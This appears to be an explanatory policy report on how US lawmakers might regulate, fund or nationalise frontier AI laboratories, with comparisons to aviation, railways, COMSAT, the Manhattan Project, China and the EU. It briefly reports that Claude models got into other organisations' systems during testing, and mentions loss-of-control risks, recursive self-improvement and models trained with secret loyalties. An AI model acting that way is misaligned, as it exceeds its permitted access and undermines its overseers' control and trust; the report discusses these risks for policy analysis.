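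Supporters of the FINRA model reply that laboratories already face delays, and that these are less predictable than the delays the model would cause. Silicon Valley leaders had complained about the administration's ad hoc interventions before it took up Bessent's proposal. The reply works only if officials stop intervening suddenly once the model is in place. A laboratory that passed its tests and still received an export order would be worse off than before.

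Sacks's point about China is weaker when applied to a review before release, because a laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits. It loses a month of sales but probably much less than a month of research. His concern about later delays is stronger, because Hassabis does not promise that the 30-day limit would survive once testing became compulsory. Congress could write the limit into law and let a release go ahead unless reviewers found a specific danger in time, but an overworked body would then approve dangerous models by default.

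*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead. Companies would be free to release models but would have to pay for the harm they caused. This avoids queues for approval and gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. It works best when victims can trace the harm to a product and the company can afford to compensate them. Both conditions may fail after a large cyberattack or an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

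### An agency modelled on aviation safety

Amodei wants Congress to create a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. In his June proposal, a qualified third party would test each model above a computing-power threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw it if it was already on sale.

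The tests could come from a government agency or from private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach. Having several evaluators would shorten the wait for tests, but laboratories might shop around for the easiest one. The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example from aviation. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

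Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists its main duties. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and a description of each high-risk model, release a risk report at least every six months, and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

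Officials could misuse a power to block models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports Sacks's prediction that they would use it to censor, by refusing to approve a model until it stopped producing what they considered disinformation. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. Those limits would prevent a regulator from openly rejecting a model over its political answers, but an official could still find a pretext, particularly in an area as loosely defined as loss of control.

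Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court. This would be of little use to a laboratory without a fast ruling, because a model can lose most of its commercial value within months. Requiring the agency to give written reasons tied to a particular test result would also help. Anthropic never received such reasons for the June controls.

### The November principles

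Amodei's June proposal dealt mainly with the release of finished models. On 30 November he set out rules that would apply much earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

1. Risk assessment: a company must assess the dangers before it trains an advanced model or uses it internally.
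2. Testing and auditing: independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators: independent inspectors work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit: a company must wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors.
5. Safeguards tied to capability: a company must meet set safety standards before it makes its models more capable.

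The speed limit, the most unusual of these, would impose a wait so that people could study a new model before it influenced the next one. It aims to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the wait would apply to models with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably.

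Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. These steps give some support to Sacks's argument in September that laboratories do not need Washington's permission to slow down. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. A single company can probably wait only a short time while its rivals are free to continue.

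The wait would be hard to enforce from outside. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so an inspector would have to find out which model wrote which code and for what purpose. Embedded evaluators could check this, because they could see the work and question the staff. Even they would struggle to apply the exception for safety research, because a tool that finds errors in training code makes a model safer and also speeds up development of the next one.

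Sacks's worry about China applies more strongly to this wait than to a review before release, because the wait slows research itself. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, since researchers could keep using the previous model. But laboratories would lose some time with each new generation, and the older model becomes a poorer substitute as AI does more of the research.

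Some safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself treats the five principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. A strong statute would still be hard to pass. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

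### Regulating the company or the model

A law can regulate models, by requiring a test for each one above some threshold, or companies, by requiring any large developer to run its whole operation safely. Hassabis starts with the model, since a developer becomes a "frontier lab" only by building one that passes the benchmarks. *Be It Enacted*, Hyperdimensional's 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law, starts with the company. It would require any developer that spends above a set amount on AI research each year to disclose how it tests for and reduces serious risks.

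The incidents of 2026 are a reason to regulate the company rather than each model. Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent this. Laboratories also use their strongest models internally for months, and may never sell some of them. Rules for the company can cover security, staff conduct and internal use all year round. They also suit products that change often, because a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about a version the company has since retrained.

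Rules based on a company's size can miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model, perhaps by copying the abilities of a larger model or by removing the safeguards from one that anyone can download. They might also impose unnecessary duties on a company that spends heavily on harmless research. An American rule of this kind would do little about a Chinese laboratory that has no offices in the United States and releases its model weights for free.

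The two approaches can work together. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train a model above a computing threshold and have large AI revenues or research budgets. Congress could give those companies the permanent duties, such as maintaining security and hosting embedded evaluators, and require a short test of any model that showed dangerous abilities, whoever made it. A small developer would then deal with the regulator only if its model showed such abilities.

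### Would the rules protect the largest laboratories?

The charge of regulatory capture depends partly on which compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety framework, producing two risk reports a year, hiring an evaluator and protecting weights from foreign spies cost roughly the same whether a laboratory has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these duties cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue at a laboratory with $10 billion in sales, but 4% at one with $500 million. Other costs grow with the business, because a company that releases more models pays for more tests, and a company with more sales loses more money when a release is delayed.

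A computing threshold alone would cover some fairly small companies. Anthropic's framework sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations done in training. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres since 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 of these a second in practice, so the training run would take roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford this, and newer chips lower the cost further.

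Under the framework's second test, a developer above the line would have duties only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That exempts nearly all start-ups, including the makers of small custom models whom Sacks wants to protect. His complaint is stronger for a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has few customers. It would face the same duties as OpenAI without OpenAI's income, and companies of this kind are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

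Anthropic proposes to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually to base them on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power in future. This is sensible for safety, but the reviews would also give large laboratories a regular opportunity to argue for rules that cover their smaller rivals.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the 60 to 90 day wait less well. The wait would mainly affect the laboratory with the most capable new model and give the others time to catch up, so a company that wanted a law to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for this one. The leading company could still gain if the law were loosely drafted, for instance if a follower's model also counted as a significant advance and had to wait just as long.

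Capture can also happen after a law passes, if the regulator comes to depend on the companies for money, staff and technical knowledge. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei's November essay dealt at length with aligning AI but not with aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argued that when only large laboratories can afford to comply with the rules, they get to write them and keep others out. The thresholds address much of his complaint about large laboratories, but not his complaint about officials.

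Congress could design the statute to reduce both kinds of capture. It could add duties in steps as a company grows, so that no firm takes on all of them at a single threshold. It could fund testing with a levy proportional to AI revenue, collected by the Treasury so that no laboratory could threaten to withhold its share. Published criteria would help small developers, and limits on officials moving straight to jobs at the laboratories would give them less reason to be lenient. The standards would also need public money, as the Council on Foreign Relations writers propose, and far more than CAISI now receives.

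## What would state ownership or a single government project look like?

A state can go further than regulation or voluntary accords by owning part of a laboratory or by running it, and it can do either without the other. The US government has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025 but has no seat on its board, as Thubron (2026) noted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. It took no ordinary equity in U.S. Steel, but it can veto plant closures and some other decisions through a special "golden share", according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. From 1917 to 1920, the government ran most of the country's railways while private shareholders still owned them.

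| Design | What the state owns | What the state can decide | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | A small share | Very little | Intel, since 2025 |
| Golden share | No ordinary equity | A veto on certain decisions | U.S. Steel, since 2025 |
| Public fund with half the stock | Half of each large AI company | It can block shareholder decisions | None on this scale |
| Soft nationalisation | Nothing | Customers, releases and security, step by step | Parts of US policy in 2026 |
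| Temporary federal control | Nothing | Daily operations | US railways, 1917–1920 |
| Public–private partnership | Few shares or none | Some board seats, and rules shared with allies | COMSAT, from 1963 |
| Single government project | Usually the models and the site | What to train and who may use it | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 |
| Public laboratories | The whole laboratory | Whatever a private owner could | US national laboratories |

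### Minority stakes

The Trump administration has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion in all, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Congress approved the large bank rescues of 2008 but has not approved the current programme, as a Cato Institute analyst points out in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Some of the deals rest on untested legal authority.

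In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute the same share to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), White House officials had been talking to Altman about the idea for more than a year. According to SAN, the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

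President Trump liked the idea of a public stake in AI companies but did not settle on a plan. In June he spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). When TIME later asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

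A source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In October the company announced a plan to put 5% of its shares into its own fund, a subsidiary that would pay for donations, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers affected by AI. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half, Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The public might receive money from the fund, but Anthropic would own it and the state would gain no shares or votes.

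### What would 5% of OpenAI give the state?

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), though The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) notes that the company had not confirmed the figure. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, up from about $43 billion at the March valuation. The $62.5 billion is roughly $180 per person in the United States, or about three days of federal spending.

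The government could not spend the money at once. OpenAI makes a loss, so it has no profits to distribute, and the government would have to sell shares to raise cash. Selling 5% of its holding each year would raise about $3.1 billion, or $9 a person. The value of its stake could also change quickly. Mint reports that the government's Intel shares reached $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks.

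A fund holding 5% of six large companies would be much bigger, worth about $800 billion according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns, as Norway's does. The $1.4 trillion is also much less than the extra $2.6 trillion they say Social Security will need by 2032.

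A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the state very little voting power. It would carry 5% of the votes if every share had one vote, and a nonprofit already controls the company. The stake would also shrink if OpenAI issued new shares to raise money. New shares equal to a tenth of its existing stock would reduce the stake to about 4.5%. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets anyone who owns at least 2% of such a company sue its directors for failing to weigh the public benefit against profit. But a lawsuit would be a slow way to influence a model's release.

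A 5% holding would not by itself let officials see model weights, attend board meetings, inspect safety tests or delay a launch. They would have to negotiate for those rights, as they did at U.S. Steel, and they could do so without taking any stock.

Anthropic is an even clearer example of how votes can differ from ownership. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $2.01 trillion, so 5% would have been worth about $100 billion. But a special class of stock gives seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). A state that bought all the other shares would have only 49.9% of the votes. A separate trust can elect or remove most of the board, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust would gain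 power once enough founders had left. To steer Anthropic through its shares, a government would therefore need the founders' consent or a new law.

### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would cover any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would apply to many companies besides the laboratories. The companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares.

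The shares would go into a fund that Sanders estimates would be worth about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. That would be a little over $1,000 per American if the government spent all of it on direct payments. Sanders told the Associated Press, in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), that the public would lose no money even if AI shares crashed. That is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares, because a crash would reduce both the fund's value and its payments.

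This fund would have real power over the companies. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would manage it, with at most four from the same party. The president would choose them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour and another would be an AI safety expert. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

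With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone. Seats on the board would matter more, because directors and managers, not shareholders, usually decide whether to train or release a model. Before the bill was published, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would get equal representation on each board, but the published summary mentions only voting shares.

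The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days. A non-AI company could not own the AI company or share directors or officers with it, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Google DeepMind would then lose the parent company whose advertising profits help pay for its research.

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, but their funds grew from oil that the state already owned or controlled. Norway's fund also caps its holdings at 10% of any public company, according to TAG24. Under the Sanders bill, private owners would give up half their property for nothing, and they would probably argue in court that the tax is a taking that requires compensation. According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

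### Control without ownership

A government worried about national security may care little about dividends. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the US government would gain control over laboratories gradually and take full ownership only as a last resort, a process it called soft nationalisation. It expected officials to choose from thirteen sets of measures, combining them to meet their security concerns at the time, and by December 2026 officials had tried several.

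| Measure that Convergence Analysis expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of laboratories | Partly in place: voluntary tests and an accord without penalties |
| Limits on who may be a customer | Used in June, when officials listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5 |
| Limits on release | Used for 18 days on Anthropic; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request |
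| Limits on staff | Used briefly, when the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models |
| Joint work with defence agencies | In place through contracts, though the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic |
| Control over computing power | In place for chip exports, but not for American laboratories at home |
| Limits on training | Proposed by Amodei, not law |
| Government shareholdings | Discussed with OpenAI |

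The forecast was mostly right about the kinds of measures the government would take and, if anything, too cautious about timing, since its example scenarios ran from 2027 to 2035. It was less accurate about direction, because government control did not only increase. The Commerce Department withdrew its June order, and the Pentagon gave up influence over a supplier when it excluded Anthropic. Officials also acted for mixed reasons, including a dispute over contract terms, whereas the model assumes a government that responds steadily to security threats.

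Convergence Analysis gave three main reasons to doubt that full nationalisation would happen. American politicians favour private competition, the laboratories inside Google and Meta are hard to separate from their parent companies, and the AI companies cost too much to buy. Critics replied that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology. If leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of world power, they argued, governments would probably find the money and pass the laws. The critics seem right about money and law, but neither would make the companies easier to run.

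A government can take extensive control of an industry without owning it, as the United States did with its railways. By late 1917, war traffic had clogged the eastern lines, and loaded freight cars were backed up at ports that could not unload them. President Wilson took over the system on 28 December under a 1916 law that let the president control transport in wartime. A new federal agency, the United States Railroad Administration, pooled cars between companies, sent freight by the shortest routes and ordered about 100,000 freight cars and 1,900 locomotives to standard designs.

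In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation at a yearly rent equal to each railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The congestion eased, but wages and other costs rose faster than fares and freight charges, and federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. Rail unions wanted the state to buy the railways, but Congress refused and returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920.

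The legal design of the railway takeover would suit AI fairly well. Congress authorised it in advance, the owners kept ownership, and the law set a deadline after the war for returning control to them. But the rent formula, which used average income over three years, would not work. A railway's past income was a fair guide to its future income, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in one quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The formula would pay Anthropic's shareholders a tiny fraction of what they expected to earn. The government would also find it harder to keep AI researchers, who can find work abroad or with a company it has not taken over. Few other employers could use railway workers' skills, and the tracks could not be moved abroad.

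### A partnership with allies

Governments could also create a new company with the laboratories as shareholders. The United States set up a similar company for satellites. President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, began work the next year. It sold $200 million of shares in 1964, half to the public and half to telephone and telegraph companies such as AT&T. The government bought no shares, but the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Federal regulators supervised the company, and NASA launched its satellites for a fee.

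COMSAT represented the United States in Intelsat, an international venture that eleven countries founded in August 1964. Members paid for the satellites and voted roughly in proportion to their investment, so COMSAT began with about 61% of the votes. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat put its first satellite into service in 1965 and covered most of the world by 1969. COMSAT lasted until 2000, when Lockheed Martin finished buying it.

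Researchers at Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, have suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. The laboratories would contribute staff and models, governments would contribute money and security, and allied countries would receive access and votes. The United States could start with a majority that later shrank, as it did with Intelsat. This arrangement would give allies a reason not to build competing systems and reduce their exposure to sudden American decisions, such as the order that cut off European users in June.

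COMSAT had an easier start than an AI partnership would. AT&T had flown its own satellite, but no company had yet built a large international business in satellites, and NASA controlled the rockets. Congress could shape the market before private firms had much to lose. COMSAT raised $200 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money, while Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion. Anthropic's investors would demand a high price to merge the company with its rivals. The partners would also have to decide who would own each laboratory's trade secrets if the venture failed.

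### A single government project

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would run some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Companies might still take part under defence contracts or by agreement, but the most important researchers would work in a secure facility and the government would make the main decisions.

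No such project existed in early December 2026, though his dates had not yet passed. Intelligence officials gained influence that year over who got access to which models, as he had expected. But six companies were still racing one another, and Trump signed an accord with them that left them in charge.

The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost around $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. Private firms did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs and a profit of one dollar. The project did not keep its secrets. Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

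Congress then turned the wartime project into a peacetime monopoly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned all nuclear fuel and the plants that made it, and information about atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone created it. Congress gradually loosened the monopoly in response to civilian demand, allowing private companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. It abolished the commission in 1974, largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

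James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, cites the commission as a warning in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He argues that it put weapons ahead of electricity, which might otherwise have cost consumers almost nothing. He is right about the commission's priorities but wrong about the price of electricity, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plants. His other main example, the early internet, also fits poorly. He blames the Defense Department for restricting access to its ARPANET network, but the department had also paid to develop it.

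The first large difference between atomic research and AI is who funded it. The US government paid for nearly all atomic research in the 1940s, while private investors have paid for AI and would expect compensation if the government took over. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in March 2026, more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Buying Anthropic at its opening price would cost more than a year's defence budget.

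A wartime government could also gather physicists who feared that Germany would build the bomb first, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries and disagree about whether anyone should build advanced systems quickly. No business ran on atomic energy in 1946, but hospitals, banks and software firms already use AI models, so the state could not make the technology secret without depriving them of tools they use. It could more easily run a secret project for only the newest models and leave those already on sale available.

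### How control of chips could end private training

The government could create a single project without buying any laboratory. Training a leading model requires at least tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The government could reserve new chips for its own project through bulk purchases or priority orders under the Defense Production Act. Congress could also pass a law allowing only that project to train models above some threshold of computing power.

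The other laboratories would remain private companies and could keep selling their existing models, but they would struggle to train better ones. Suppose a laboratory has a quarter of the country's AI computing power when the government cuts off its supply of new chips, and the national total then doubles every year. After three years, the laboratory would have about 3% of the total, even if none of its chips had worn out. Its best researchers would probably have left for the project well before then.

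This method is cheaper than a purchase, because the state would probably owe the owners no compensation, but it would be hard to run. The same chips train models and answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to check what each large data centre was doing. Better training methods would steadily reduce the number of chips a rival needed. The rule also would not bind laboratories in China, or any company that trained its models on foreign-owned chips abroad.

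Trump has also considered buying part of Nvidia. In November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" to but worried about legal problems, according to CBS News. A golden share with a veto over large sales would let the government decide who gets the company's chips, even if it owned no other stock, while an ordinary shareholding like the one in Intel would not.

### Safeguards inside a single project

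A single project would have no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes, so most of its safeguards would have to be internal. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought proposed several in a 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power. Developers would train the models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order. Independent experts would examine the models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve one person or faction. Several bodies would have access to the most capable systems, so that no official could use them alone.

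The Atomic Energy Commission had some comparable protections. Five civilians ran it, and the law required them to keep a special committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The committee was well informed, but over time it became a champion of nuclear power and lost much of its independence from the agency. An AI project might do better with overseers who changed regularly and had no part in promoting the technology. Sanders's rule that no party may hold more than four of seven seats would also suit a project's governing board. These measures would help little if a president could dismiss the overseers at will. Congress would therefore have to protect their terms in law, but courts have recently been skeptical of such protection.

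### Buying laboratories after a crash

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies only if investors give up on them. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist, not the senator.) They argue that leading models lose their value within months and that cheaper rivals offer much the same service. The government would divide the companies into public laboratories, which would develop the models under the oversight of Congress, and local or regional utilities, which would run the data centres and charge regulated prices, as many public water and power suppliers do.

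A crash would solve the problem of price, but it would not remove the running costs. If OpenAI lost 95% of its value, the whole company would cost $62.5 billion, the same as a 5% stake today. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, four times the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. The government could buy a bankrupt company's models and equipment without taking on most of its computing contracts, but it would then have to decide how much new computing power taxpayers should fund.

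Investors have not rejected either company so far. Anthropic listed at more than $2 trillion in November, though OpenAI postponed its listing and accepted a smaller funding round than it had wanted. The plan also depends on whether other AI companies fail. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service scales and let those who objected leave. Many might stay if the whole industry had collapsed, but if Google and Meta survived on their advertising income, they could hire the best researchers, and the state would own two laboratories without the people who had made them valuable.

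## How do China, the EU and the UK deal with their AI developers?

China controls its private AI laboratories through permits, investment and informal guidance. The European Union has a published law, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on the companies' cooperation. A Chinese state fund already has voting rights in DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known laboratories, although DeepSeek's founder still runs it. American politicians are still debating whether the state should own shares in AI laboratories. China has strong laboratories, while the EU and the UK depend mainly on American models.

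### China steers without taking over

Under rules from 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. This applies to services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. Before filing, the developer tests the model, mainly for content that the state forbids. At least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

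China's regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. China therefore requires the kind of approval before release that David Sacks fears in the United States, and its companies still launch many models. But checking for forbidden content is much easier than checking whether a model can hack into a bank, so the Chinese system is poor evidence of how long a safety review would take.

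China's 2023 rules exempt research, internal use and services for customers abroad, so a laboratory can train a model and use it privately without filing anything. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download and alter.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials influence companies through government purchases, the allocation of computing power, technical standards and Communist Party channels. They have little need to seize a laboratory, and doing so might drive away the researchers who make it valuable. The article expects harder measures only in unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan or resistance from an indispensable laboratory. It also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, but a senior American official told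 Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round gave the state better terms than private investors. According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters story that Reuters could not verify, the company raised over $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Private investors had to invest through a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national AI investment fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no restriction on when it can sell.

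Liang supplied about $3 billion of the money himself, so the outside investors together would own only about 9% of DeepSeek, and the state fund would own less than that. The fund could not outvote Liang, so the state's real power over the company comes from something other than this stake.

Top AI staff at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission too. The government made part of this policy public on 15 September, when it introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological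 security, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). These limits may keep knowledge in China, but they also give ambitious young engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Its Chinese founders raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by an American investor. They closed their offices in China that July and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company in December for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation in January 2026. In March they summoned two co-founders to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

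That spring China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, although Manus was a Singapore company and Meta had already begun to use its technology. A person familiar with the agency's thinking said that a completed deal was hard to reverse and that the order was mainly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But the order had more effect than this person expected. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

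Carl Li, a Chinese lawyer quoted by Business Standard, concluded that regulators may now consider where a company developed its technology and where its founders come from, as well as where it is registered. Beijing has also told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance that they need approval before taking American investment, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Founders can plan for an approval requirement much more easily than for an order that cancels a sale months after it closed.

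### The EU's published duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is close to the kind of law that Amodei wants for the United States, except that it does not require developers to get approval before they release a model. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

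The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's proposal. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act gives the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A laboratory with $60 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.8 billion. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

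A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act and adds detail that the Act lacks. For example, it gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French laboratory Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

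Meta refused to sign the code at all. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that didn't sign would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. It did not rewrite the code or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so Meta avoided the code's extra commitments but still had to comply with the Act.

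Other critics got more of what they wanted. In the same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models in force. American officials also attack the Act. At a summit in Delhi in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan promised to keep criticising it, according to Antena 3's *Macron apără regulile UE privind inteligența artificială*.

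The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe but cannot make an American laboratory sell one there. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny reported in *Vrcholný pracovní oběd šéfů AI firem a lídrů ekonomicky vyspělých zemí G7* that when Washington's export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, the EU asked for a model at least to study and did not get one. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI companies, according to an AP report published by Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

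### The UK's testing by agreement

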